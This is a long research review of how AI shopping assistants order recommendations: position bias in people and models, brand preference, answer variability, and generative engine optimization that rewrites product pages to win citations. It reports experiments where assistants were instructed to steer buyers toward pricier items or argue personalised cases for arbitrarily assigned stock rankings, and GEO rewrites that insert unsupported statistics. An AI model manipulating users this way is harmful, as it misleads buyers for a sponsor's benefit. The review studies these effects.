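First place could be more valuable in a carousel than in the written list that a chatbot usually gives, because readers may have to swipe to see later books. A written list of five laptops, with a sentence on each, might fit on one screen.

The catalogue could have had the opposite effect. It came from two lists of the decade's best books on the review site Goodreads, and frequent readers probably recognised many of the titles. In Ho and Imai's study of ballots, order seemed to matter most to people with little other information. Someone who can't tell one budget laptop from another may rely on position more than a keen reader choosing a book, so the true figure for laptops could be higher or lower than 27%.

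The design also compares first place only with the average of the other four, so the maker of C can't learn from it how much moving from third to second would help. Since the sponsored book was listed first in every chat version, we can't tell from the results whether the same arguments would have worked for a book in fifth place. They might have worked less well if some readers never read that far, or just as well if the model's text drew readers to the book wherever it was listed.

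### What people read first

The attention explanation predicts that people look most at the top of an answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026) used webcams to record where 59 crowd workers looked while asking chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest.

The length of the answer made a large difference. Workers quickly reached the end of short answers and then reread them, but they spent more of their time near the start of long ones. A list of five laptops with one sentence each is presumably a short answer, so most buyers would reach E. Fewer might reach the end of an AI Mode answer with several sections and shopping panels.

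Layout also affected where workers looked. When two answers appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand one they focused a little further on, around the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines. Reading habits also varied greatly between workers, as some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer at all.

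Webcams track eyes less precisely than laboratory equipment. These workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate the answers, so they may have read more carefully than shoppers do. In the AI Mode study, Citation Labs classed 70% of tasks as skimming. Indig, writing about the same study, describes AI Mode users as careful readers, but bases this on how long people in an earlier study spent with the text, which is a poor guide to how carefully they read it.

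What people read first can also change how they take in what follows. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions*, using the AI-written summaries that Amazon shows with customer reviews. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags. They first rated each product from its description. Half then read the AI summary followed by four reviews, and half read the reviews first. Both groups rated the product again after each step. The researchers made negative summaries from positive ones, and vice versa, by reversing the judgments, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up".

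The summary changed people's attitude to the product more when it came before the reviews. The fitted model implies an average shift in the summary's direction of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews were about equally influential in either position. If the second source simply had less to add, the reviews should have lost influence too. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had moved them more.

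The experiment varied the order of two sources about one product, so it can't show whether people favour the first of five products. It is relevant to chatbots because buyers usually see the assistant's description before anything else. A buyer reads that laptop A "has a good screen for the money" and may then open the reviews. The assistant's wording is therefore in the more influential position, though the reviews could still undo its effect if the buyer reads them. In Olivo's study, 74% of people read reviews when a business's Google profile appeared, but most people in the Citation Labs study never clicked anything.

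### Influence without much trust

People may follow a ranking because they trust the ranker, but two experiments with assistants suggest that people can also follow an assistant's advice without thinking especially highly of it.

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. A control group used ordinary search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. All three AI groups spent more than the control group, and the customised version raised spending by more than a euro on average. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings, although ratings may not reflect every advantage of a more expensive item, such as how long it lasts.

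Participants with AI help reported less trust than those using search and found the task harder, yet they spent more. Zac and Gal attribute this to the assistants drawing attention to well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best sellers, and to the slightly warmer language of the steering version. One reply suggested that a better black T-shirt might save the buyer money in the long run. The researchers didn't vary the order of the products, so the experiment concerns which products people see and how the assistant describes them. Even without position bias, an assistant could raise what people spend by changing which products it shows.

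In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank the stocks of three anonymous drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The software rotated through all six possible orders of the stocks to decide which ranking the assistant would defend as its own judgment. The stock the assistant placed first was therefore no better, on average, than the one it placed last.

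After a conversation with no personal details, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking of the stocks. When the assistant tied the same evidence to the participant's age, work, income or values, 59.2% changed their ranking, and their rankings moved closer to the order the assistant had been assigned. These participants felt more influenced but rated the assistant as no more correct or trustworthy. Because every participant talked to the assistant, some of the 35.0% may have changed their ranking without being influenced by it. The assistant also opened with its full ranking and then argued at length for its top stock, so position, argument and endorsement all favoured the same stock.

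### Measuring each influence separately

The books experiment gives the clearest split so far. Of the 61.2% who chose a sponsored book under persuasion, 20 points correspond to chance, 6.8 to being listed first and 34.4 to the model's comments on the books. Those comments combine description with endorsement. "This one is perfect for you" both describes a book and recommends it, and a caveat about a competing book both describes that book and discourages readers from choosing it. The 6.8 points may also include a little endorsement, because readers didn't know that the first book had been chosen at random and could have taken its position as the assistant's recommendation.

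There is little other evidence on position alone. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports an order effect of four percentage points, not statistically significant, in a comparison group of people choosing products outside a chatbot. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps a chatbot's answer fixed and moves an advertisement to four places in and around it, but it measures which whole answer people prefer. People may well prefer an answer with the ad at the end and still buy more from an ad at the top.

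The same method would work for recommendations. An assistant could show each buyer the five laptops in a random order, without changing the sentence about each one. It could also label one laptop "Best overall" at random, independently of the order. Comparing laptops in different places would show the effect of position, and comparing labelled with unlabelled laptops would show the effect of endorsement. Randomly varying the sentences would isolate the effect of description. The label would mislead some buyers unless the test used only laptops as closely matched as A, B and C, where hardly anyone could say the label was on the wrong one.

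Until someone reports such a test, the makers of A and B can't reliably estimate how many buyers they would gain from first place in a chatbot's answer. If laptop buyers resemble the book readers, moving from an average lower place to the top would win B about nine more buyers in every 100. An assistant that promoted B as strongly as the models promoted their sponsored books could win it several times that number.

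## What decides the order in which an assistant lists things?

An assistant may list laptop A first because A looks best on the evidence, because A's review came first in the model's input, because the brand appeared in the model's training data, or by chance. Several of these factors can affect the same answer. A search engine sorts its links by a score, but a generative engine produces its order in several steps, and each step can move a laptop up or down the list.

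### From the question to the list

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the steps that produce an answer. The engine first determines whether to search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. If it searches, it retrieves a set of documents and reranks them by how well they fit the question. The top documents go into the model's context, and the model writes an answer with citations. Each step can depend on the wording of the question, the user's location and history, the date, and chance. A seller sees the answer, but not which documents the engine retrieved or how it ranked them.

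An engine that cites only pages it has retrieved can cite a page only if every step goes the page's way. The chance of a citation is therefore a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved given search) × Pr(cited given retrieved)

Here "retrieved" means that the page also passed reranking and reached the context. Suppose the engine searches for 80% of questions about budget laptops, retrieves a certain review of B in 25% of those searches, and cites it in 40% of the answers where it was retrieved. The review then appears in 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 8% of answers. Suppose a second review of B is so clear that the engine cites it 90% of the time after retrieving it, but retrieves it in only 5% of searches. That review appears in 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 3.6% of answers. Even if the engine cited it every time it was retrieved, the figure would be only 4%. Martinez concludes more generally that a high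 chance of citation after retrieval does not make up for a low chance of retrieval.

The formula covers only pages, but the model may also list a laptop from memory. If the engine answers 20% of questions without searching and names B in half of those answers, that alone puts B in 10% of all answers, regardless of its reviews. The model will almost never name a new brand that barely appears in its training data this way.

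Even the first step, whether an AI answer appears at all, can vary between identical queries. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google showed an AI Overview (its summary above the search results) for repeated queries.

### How much does a model favour what it reads first?

The documents in the context have to be in some order, and that order can introduce input-order bias. Researchers measure this bias by shuffling the options.

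In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) gave twelve models a traveller's request with descriptions of five invented hotels and asked for one recommendation. They randomised the order of the hotels along with each hotel's price, rating and other details, so the first hotel was on average no better than the rest. Each model made 3,024 choices. The models recommended the second hotel 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, the third 2.4 points less often, the fourth 3.6 and the fifth 3.7. The first hotel got about 22% of the recommendations, compared with the 20% it would have got without position bias.

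One older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Every model made the same number of choices, so this one alone accounts for more than half of the average effect. The other eleven, which ranged from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the much newer Claude Fable 5, averaged only about one or two points.

Baig and colleagues also express the bias in dollars. A hotel lost 30 points when its price rose by $120 a night, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so the average advantage of being listed first was worth about $12 a night. A rating of 4.7 stars instead of 3.9 was worth about $126.

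*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found much larger position effects in ACES, a simulated online shop where a model buys a product for a user. Eight products appeared in two rows of four. All three models tested for this favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right side. The fitted statistical model implies that, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

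The bias persisted when the models received a plain ranked list without images, so the page layout doesn't explain it. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. Updating Gemini 2.5 Flash did change which row it favoured, from the bottom one in the preview version to the top one in the official release.

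These models are now old, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the options they chose from may explain more. The hotels differed widely in price and rating, so one of the five was often clearly better. The products in ACES were more alike after statistical adjustment for their other differences. If models use input order mainly to break ties, it would matter more in ACES.

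In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo had models choose between two headphones or two coffee machines, usually with a marketing claim attached to one of them. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, where chance would give 50%. The share rose to about 65% when the claim had little influence. When two identical products had the same price and no claim, all the models chose the first almost every time. But for the models that respond strongly to price, making the first product at most 3.2% more expensive cancelled this advantage. For GPT-4o mini, this took a 14% higher price. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that chose the first option in about 97% of trials, still favoured it when it was 80% more expensive.

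For the five laptops, this suggests that a good model would rarely put E above A just because E's review came first, but it could easily put B or C above A if one of their reviews came first.

The same audit shows how a careless test can miss the bias completely. If researchers list laptop A first in half of the trials and laptop B first in the other half, a model that always takes the first option will choose each laptop 50% of the time and look indifferent between them. To detect the bias, researchers have to record the chosen laptop's position as well as which laptop it was.

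### Long lists, reasoning and a comparison with people

The bias can grow with the number of options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small open models questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 candidates. As the list grew, the models chose early candidates more often and were more likely to miss a correct answer that came late. Adding irrelevant text of comparable length did not consistently cause the same drop in accuracy, so the number of competing options seems to matter in itself. In shopping, this would matter most when an engine picks five products to list from dozens in its context.

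It is less clear whether reasoning reduces position bias. In Lin and colleagues' tests, asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step made it more accurate but barely reduced its lean towards early options. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found more benefit from reasoning in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned with low effort. Some models neglected products in the middle of the list, and higher effort reduced that neglect in all of them. An 8-billion-parameter model may gain less from reasoning than the models in Wadi and Ma's study. If so, the order of the context should matter more when an assistant answers quickly with little reasoning than when it reasons for longer.

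Position may bias people more than it biases the models. In the same study, a low rank made AI agents less likely to open a listing, as it does with people, but the effect was smaller than in people and the agents searched more widely.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave 13 models the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs in random order and told them to pick four to assess. Most models chose almost evenly from all parts of the list. Only two of the weaker ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, showed a modest preference for early titles. In Music Lab, the 2006 experiment on which the study is based, people who saw 48 songs in a random list favoured the early ones far more than the models did.

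The attention explanation fits this difference, because reaching the 48th title takes a person some effort, while a model processes the whole list anyway. But the two tasks differed, since the people listened to songs and could stop after one, whereas the models read titles and had to choose exactly four. The models were also assigned ages, countries and favourite genres, which gave them a basis for choosing other than position. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that a matched experiment is needed.

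The two biases can also combine. In the books experiment, being listed first in the answer raised a book's chance of being chosen by about 8.5 percentage points over an average lower place. If having its review first in the context raises B's chance of being listed first by 3 points, as in the hotel audit, B gains 0.03 × 8.5, or about a quarter of a point, which is two or three more buyers in every thousand. With a model as biased as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gain would be about 22 in every thousand. This rough calculation mixes results for hotels and books, and it leaves out the larger loss to a laptop that drops off the list.

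These tests put the context in random order, but in a real engine the reranking step has usually put the most relevant documents on top. A model that favors the top documents is therefore also relying on the search system's ranking, which can be as reasonable as a reader doing the same. But a page that is ranked highly, whether on merit or through optimization, may benefit a second time when the model reads it.

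### Averaging over shuffles and choosing one at a time

Telling a model to ignore the order has little effect, so the more promising remedies change the procedure. One is to run the model several times with the options in different orders and combine the results. With five laptops, five runs are enough to put each laptop in each position once, much as California rotates candidates on its ballots. The other is iterative selection, in which the model picks the best option, the software removes it from the list, and the model picks again from the rest.

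Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, compared both with an ordinary single pass, using the model Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how similar two rankings are with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five laptops form ten pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of A and B, which are adjacent, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The table shows the results for lists of 30 films.

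| Method | τ when the input order is reversed | τ across random shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Averaging over shuffles | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Iterative selection | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The last column shows the share of film pairs that change order between two shuffles. It is about 25% with a single pass, 16% with averaging and 11% with iterative selection. Each average combined only three rankings, so more runs would probably have lowered the 16% further.

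An average over random shuffles shouldn't depend on the starting order, so it is odd that averaging appears useless in the reversal column. The published procedure compares individual rankings, so the 0.48 may apply to the rankings before Bito and colleagues averaged them.

A more consistent ranking isn't always better. Compared with a single pass, iterative selection raised the share of the user's known favourites that reached the top five from 43% to 50% with 30 films, but lowered it from 53% to 44% with 30 books. The gains are clearer for questions with a correct answer. In Lin and colleagues' tests with 160 candidates, averaging over shuffles raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, as did choosing within small groups and then among the winners.

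Both remedies cost money, since ranking 30 films takes about 30 rounds of selection instead of a single pass. Neither helps a laptop whose reviews never reached the context. When A, B and C are nearly equal, averaging shows that they are close, but the assistant still has to put one first. It could choose at random, though whether it should is a question about fairness more than about the model's accuracy.

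### Do models prefer well-known brands?

Models acquire some preferences in training. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. In each set, one product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. An unbiased model would have picked it about 10% of the time.

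The preference weakened quickly once the products differed. Pooling the models, Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand would win half of its contests with the known one if its rating were just 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Both estimates are interpolations between identical products and the smallest difference tested. The models also differed widely. With the smallest difference in rating, the unknown brand won 92% of the contests with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. The pattern was similar for USB cables and batteries.

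Across their experiments, product data explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, position in the input list explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. If all the products had been as closely matched as laptops A, B and C, product data would have explained less of the variation, and brand and position would have explained more.

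A preference for familiar brands can be reasonable. A person who knows nothing else about two creams might also choose the brand they have heard of, because a company with many customers has more to lose from a bad product. But the model's preference comes from its training text, where a brand's prominence may reflect its advertising spending or age as much as its quality. A good new laptop from an unknown maker would start at a disadvantage because little has been written about it.

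Baig and colleagues found that the models recommended hotels belonging to a major chain 1.8 points less often than independent ones, but the descriptions didn't name the chain, so the models had no brand to recognise. The invented hotel names had a small but statistically significant effect on the choices, even though they were chosen to suggest nothing about quality.

Different models can also favour different brands. Given the same eight products in Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. A buyer's choice of assistant may therefore affect the order as much as anything a seller does.

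### The same question, a different list

The order also varies when one person asks one assistant the same question twice. Rand Fishkin of the audience research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the AI tracking company Gumshoe had 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, and collected 2,961 answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that two answers to the same prompt contained the same brands less than one time in 100, and listed them in the same order about one time in 1,000. Some answers named two or three options and others ten or more.

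An exact match is a very strict test, so lists can match less than 1% of the time even when every brand appears in three answers out of four. Suppose ten brands each have an independent 75% chance of appearing in an answer. The chance that a given brand is in both of two answers or in neither is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the chance that this holds for all ten is 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%. The real data look somewhat like this example, since some brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of question. Lists were also more stable in small markets, such as regional services, than in large ones, such as novels.

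A brand's presence in AI answers is fairly stable, but its rank is much less so. Fishkin and O'Donnell conclude that tracking rank is close to meaningless, while tracking how often a brand appears may be useful. Gumshoe has a commercial interest in the claim that tracking appearances is useful. The volunteers presumably differed in location and history, so personalization could explain some of the seemingly random variation.

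The sources behind the answers show similar instability. Martinez describes a 45-day study by Schulte and colleagues that compared the sources an engine cited on different days, dividing the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across both answers. The overlap was about 0.34 to 0.42, which means five or six shared sources if each answer cites ten. Repeating the question within 24 hours gave similar figures, so fresh news can't explain most of the change.

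Sielinski, who works at a company that measures AI visibility, sent the same 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4% to 8%). Because these intervals overlap, a single round of 200 questions was not enough to show which site the engine cited more. Sielinski also found that the cited pages had mostly not changed between rounds, which suggests that the engines caused the variation in citations.

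Much of the randomness probably enters before the model chooses. Baig and colleagues gave each of eleven models the same hotels in the same order five times, and eight of them, including all the Claude and Gemini models, chose the same hotel every time. Picking one of five hotels is easier than writing an open list, where small differences in wording can build up, so writing the list must add some variation too. But the changing sources suggest that the model often starts from different evidence.

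### Judgment and accident in a single answer

Suppose an assistant ranks the five laptops by estimated quality, but input order, changing sources and randomness in generating the answer together shift each laptop's score up or down. If these shifts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, A (80) ranks above E (60) in 99.8% of answers but above B (79) in only 56%. Someone who reads only one answer can't tell that A's place above E is almost entirely due to judgment, while its place above B is largely due to chance.

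The assistant's explanation is unlikely to reveal the difference. In the hotel audit, the models mentioned a hotel's place in the list in at most 0.7% of their stated reasons, even though it affected their choices. An assistant that put A first because of where A's review appeared would probably still give A's screen as the reason.

If a user repeats a question and A and B keep changing places, they are probably close. But repetition can't expose an influence that is the same every time. If the engine always retrieves A's review first, or the model is always biased toward A's brand, A will lead every answer, and its steady lead will look like merit. Testing for such an influence requires reordering the documents or changing the laptop's brand name while keeping everything else fixed. Outside researchers can do that with made-up hotels, but on the live product only the company that runs the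 assistant controls what goes into the context.

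## How is commercial content tuned to win a place in the answer?

Sellers can't decide what goes into an assistant's context, but they write much of the text that could end up there. The maker of laptop B controls its product page and shop listings, and can try to influence what reviewers publish. Since 2023, researchers have tested which changes to such text make an engine use more of it or rank the product higher. In most of these tests, a language model rewrites one page, and the researchers compare the engine's answers before and after.

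### The paper that named GEO

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 10,000 queries, most of them requests for information and only about a tenth related to buying or similar transactions. For each query, they fetched the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations, based on all five pages. They then had a language model rewrite one of the pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again.

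The researchers tried nine kinds of rewrite. Four added quotations, statistics, references to sources, or more keywords from the query. The other five changed the style, making the text simpler, more fluent, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words.

An answer woven from five pages doesn't rank its sources in a simple list, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the text each source supplied. Their main metric, position-adjusted word count, is

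score = Σ |*s*| · *e*^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) ÷ Σ |*s*|

The first sum covers the sentences that cite the source, and the second covers every sentence in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer and *n* is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several sources, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100% across the sources in each answer.

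In an answer of four equally long sentences, each citing a different source, the first sentence has a weight of *e*^(−1/4), or 0.78, and the last *e*^(−1), or 0.37. Moving a source's only sentence from last to first therefore multiplies its score by *e*^(3/4), or about 2.1. After rescaling, its share rises from 17% to 35%.

This discount assumes that readers pay less attention to later text. Aggarwal and colleagues based it on studies of clicks on search results and didn't check it on people reading AI answers. It also treats short and long answers almost alike, since the first sentence counts at most 2.7 times as much as the last, however long the answer is. But in Chang and colleagues' eye-tracking study, where people looked depended a good deal on length.

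### What the 40% means

Adding quotations worked best, raising the average score from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2% and adding references to 24.6%, while adding extra keywords, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. These results are the basis for the paper's headline claim that visibility can rise by up to 40%. Martinez complains that people often repeat this claim as a general promise of a high rank in ChatGPT.

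The figure means that a page's share of the weighted text rose from about 19% to 27%. The researchers didn't measure readers, clicks or sales. All five pages were in the model's context from the start, so the chance of retrieval didn't change. In a test on Perplexity, a commercial engine, the gain was smaller, from 24.1% to 29.1%. According to Martinez, the researchers uploaded the texts there as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

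A seller can also learn little from the 40% figure about winning first place. Without the discount for position, quotations raised a page's share of the words from 19.5% to 27.8%, an increase of 43%. If the rewritten pages had moved towards the top of the answer, the position-adjusted score should have grown faster than the unadjusted share. It grew slightly more slowly, so practically all of the gain came from extra words.

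Some of the added material may have been false. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite adds a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a passage about robots and work that had contained no figure. That page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez notes that the experiment didn't strictly require added statistics and references to be true, so an honest seller with few real numbers to add might gain less.

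Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the one Google had ranked fifth became 115% more visible and the one ranked first became 30% less visible. They take this as a sign that GEO could help small websites compete. But a page in fifth place on Google already ranks above almost every other page on the subject, so the result offers little to the many small sites that never reach the model's context.

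### Do rewrites move a product up the list?

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how many places a product moved in a chatbot's recommendations after its description was rewritten. In these product tests, GPT-4o mini usually read ten descriptions and recommended the best five. The benchmark covered retail products, video games, books and three kinds of factual and opinion questions. The paper reports a statistically significant gain in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain, although its table lists ten methods in six domains, which would make 60. With Claude 3.5 Haiku there were no significant gains, and in retail every rewrite moved products down on average.

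The most successful method kept the original description unchanged and added a summary for language models above it. In retail, this moved products up 0.36 places on average. About 26% rose, 13% fell and 61% stayed in place. Placing the same kind of description first in the model's context moved the product up 2.77 places, nearly eight times as far.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimization (SEO), which aims at a higher rank in search results, matters more than rewriting text for the model. Their comparison favors SEO because they moved the document to the top themselves, whereas a real seller would have to work for a higher rank and might not get it. Even a high rank in ordinary search may not be enough. Martinez describes an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary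 results, and 27% from the top 100.

A product gained most when it was the only one of ten with a summary. The average gain fell steadily towards zero as other sellers added summaries, because one product can rise only if another falls.

Puerto and colleagues' poor results may be partly due to the model that did the rewriting, GPT-4o mini. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) compared seven rewriters in *E-GEO*. They turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 shopping requests and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 test cases they rewrote one listing chosen at random, and five models ranked all ten listings before and after. With the simplest prompt, a single sentence asking for a description that a language model would rank higher, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each moved the product up by an average of nearly 0.6 places, while GPT-4o mini moved it down by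 an average of 0.36. A seller with a good model might therefore do better than *C-SEO Bench* suggests.

With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, 11 of 15 common GEO techniques did worse than the simple prompt, and the best of the other four gained 0.14 places. An authoritative tone moved a product down about 0.6 places, and the style of an advertisement moved it down 1.8.

Bagga and colleagues then had a language model improve the recipes. The model repeatedly revised the instructions based on how the rewritten listings ranked with four engines. Results improved in 63 of 75 combinations of recipe and engine, including most of those with two engines that the process had never used. The 15 recipes also became more alike, with instructions to keep to the facts, match the words buyers are likely to use and make the text easy to scan. Even the best recipe still gained only about 0.3 places on average. On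 this evidence, a seller would do better to give the one-sentence prompt to a stronger model.

Half a place is a small gain in a list of ten, but it could matter to the maker of B, which is only a point behind A. In the books experiment, first place brought about 8.5 more buyers per 100 than an average lower place. At that rate, a rewrite that put B ahead of A in one answer out of five would gain B 0.2 × 8.5, or 1.7, buyers per 100 people who ask.

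### Which page does the model cite first?

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tested how individual features of a page affect citation. They gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in one feature, such as whether the review stated a price, and recorded which version the answer cited first. They replaced brand names with invented ones and showed each pair in both orders, except when testing position itself. The tests covered 18 features and six models, for a total of 252,000 trials.

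The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 6 means that the model cites the favoured version first about six times for every time it cites the other first, or in 6/7 of trials. The table shows some of the results converted in this way, with the range across the six models.

| Favoured version | Share of first citations |
|---|---|
| On the topic of the question | over 99% |
| Listed first in the context | over 99% |
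| Dated 2026, not 2019 | 94% to nearly 100% |
| States a price | 86% to nearly 100% |
| Compares the product with others | 62% to 88% |
| Organized sections, not dense paragraphs | 44% to 63% |

The figure for position looks extreme partly because the two reviews were otherwise the same, like the identical products in Buecheler and colleagues' audit. Better content can overcome the order. If a version gets nearly all the first citations when the researchers show both orders, it must often be cited first even when it appears second.

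Some of these features, such as a listed price, help buyers. But a seller can change a page's date without checking any of its facts, and Vishwakarma and colleagues still list updating timestamps among the quick wins for companies. All three work at Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out a GEO workflow based on these results. They measured only citations, and an answer can cite a review of B first and still recommend A.

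Martinez cites experiments by Wan and colleagues in which models given conflicting sources favoured text that closely matched the question, often over text with signs of credibility such as scientific references. A page that repeats a buyer's question and answers it directly may therefore be chosen over a more careful one.

### Optimizers that learn what an engine likes

Researchers have also built software that automatically identifies what kind of content an engine favors. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AutoGEO. It collects an engine's answers to thousands of questions and, for each question, finds the two source pages that differ most in visibility. A language model explains the difference between them and condenses the explanation into a short insight. The system then merges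 the insights into general rules and discards those that are vague or unreliable. One of the remaining rules is to cover a topic comprehensively. Another, for shopping questions, is to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

AutoGEO can then put the rules into a prompt for a large model, which rewrites the seller's page. It can also train a small model to do the rewriting, by having it write several versions of a page and rewarding it more for those that gain visibility, follow the rules and keep the original meaning.

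On shopping questions with Gemini as the engine, the large model raised a page's share of the answer from 18.3% to 34.1%. The best hand-written method reached 23.0%, and the small model reached 25.3% at less than 1% of the large model's cost. With an old Claude model as the engine, the large model raised the share only from 20.7% to 23.5%. The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by about 80% on research questions, but Gemini's rules for shopping overlapped by only 35% to 40% with its rules for more general questions, so a seller could probably reuse advice across engines more safely than across subjects.

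Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, observe that fixed rewrites fail to help nearly half of all pages. Their system keeps an archive of rewriting strategies, sorted by features such as tone and format. A language model keeps producing variations, and each one enters the archive if it beats the current best strategy of its type or differs enough from the rest. The archive can therefore keep both a good assertive list and a good plain explanation. A second, smaller model, the critic, learns to predict how much each strategy would help a given page. It then picks a sequence of strategies for that page, so the system doesn't have to test every draft on the engine.

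Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 46.4%. The system kept 98.1% of its performance with only 41.2% as much feedback from the engine, which matters to a seller who pays for each query.

Both systems started with the seller's page among the retrieved documents, as Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment did. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare GEO methods. This setup makes the effect of a rewrite easier to isolate, but it leaves out retrieval, the step at which most pages fail.

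### A better page that the engine no longer finds

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) restored that step in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a collection of 171,003 web pages and an engine that searched it by keyword, reranked the results and gave the top ten to GPT-5 mini. For each of 2,700 queries, they chose a page that had reached the model, rewrote it without using the query, returned it to the collection and ran the search again. The table shows the effect of rewriting only the main text.

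| | Original page | Average of ten rewrites | AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top 20 retrieved | 58% | 53% | 37% |
| Reached the model | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 39% |

Of the rewritten pages that reached the model, it cited 47 of 84 (56%), compared with 50% of the originals. For AutoGEO's rewrites, the figure was 67%. Rewriting therefore seems to help a page once it is in the context, which fits the earlier experiments, but too many rewritten pages drop out before they get there. The 56% and 67% may slightly overstate the benefit of rewriting, since the model might have cited the surviving pages more often anyway.

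The losses may also look worse than they are. Every page had reached the model before the rewrite, so the number of pages reaching it could only fall, and some pages near the cut-off would probably have dropped out after any change.

The loss of visibility also depended heavily on the type of search. Keyword search ranks pages with unusual words lower, and one rewrite had replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines". Kim and colleagues found that presence in the top 20 fell by 9% on average with keyword search, but by only 2% with a search based on meaning. For AutoGEO, the drops were 36% and 2%. Sellers don't know exactly how commercial engines retrieve pages, so they can't tell which of these losses to expect.

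Rewriting only the title, headings, description and machine-readable labels had the opposite effect, raising presence in the top 20 by 22% but citations by only 2%. Kim and colleagues then designed a method that puts key facts in those fields and the main claim at the start of the text. It raised citations from 50% to 58%, the best result in their tests, but nobody else has yet reported trying it. Shopping was the only one of nine subject areas where all ten earlier rewrites reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are often well organized already, and that rewriting can spoil the casual tone that suits a request for gift ideas.

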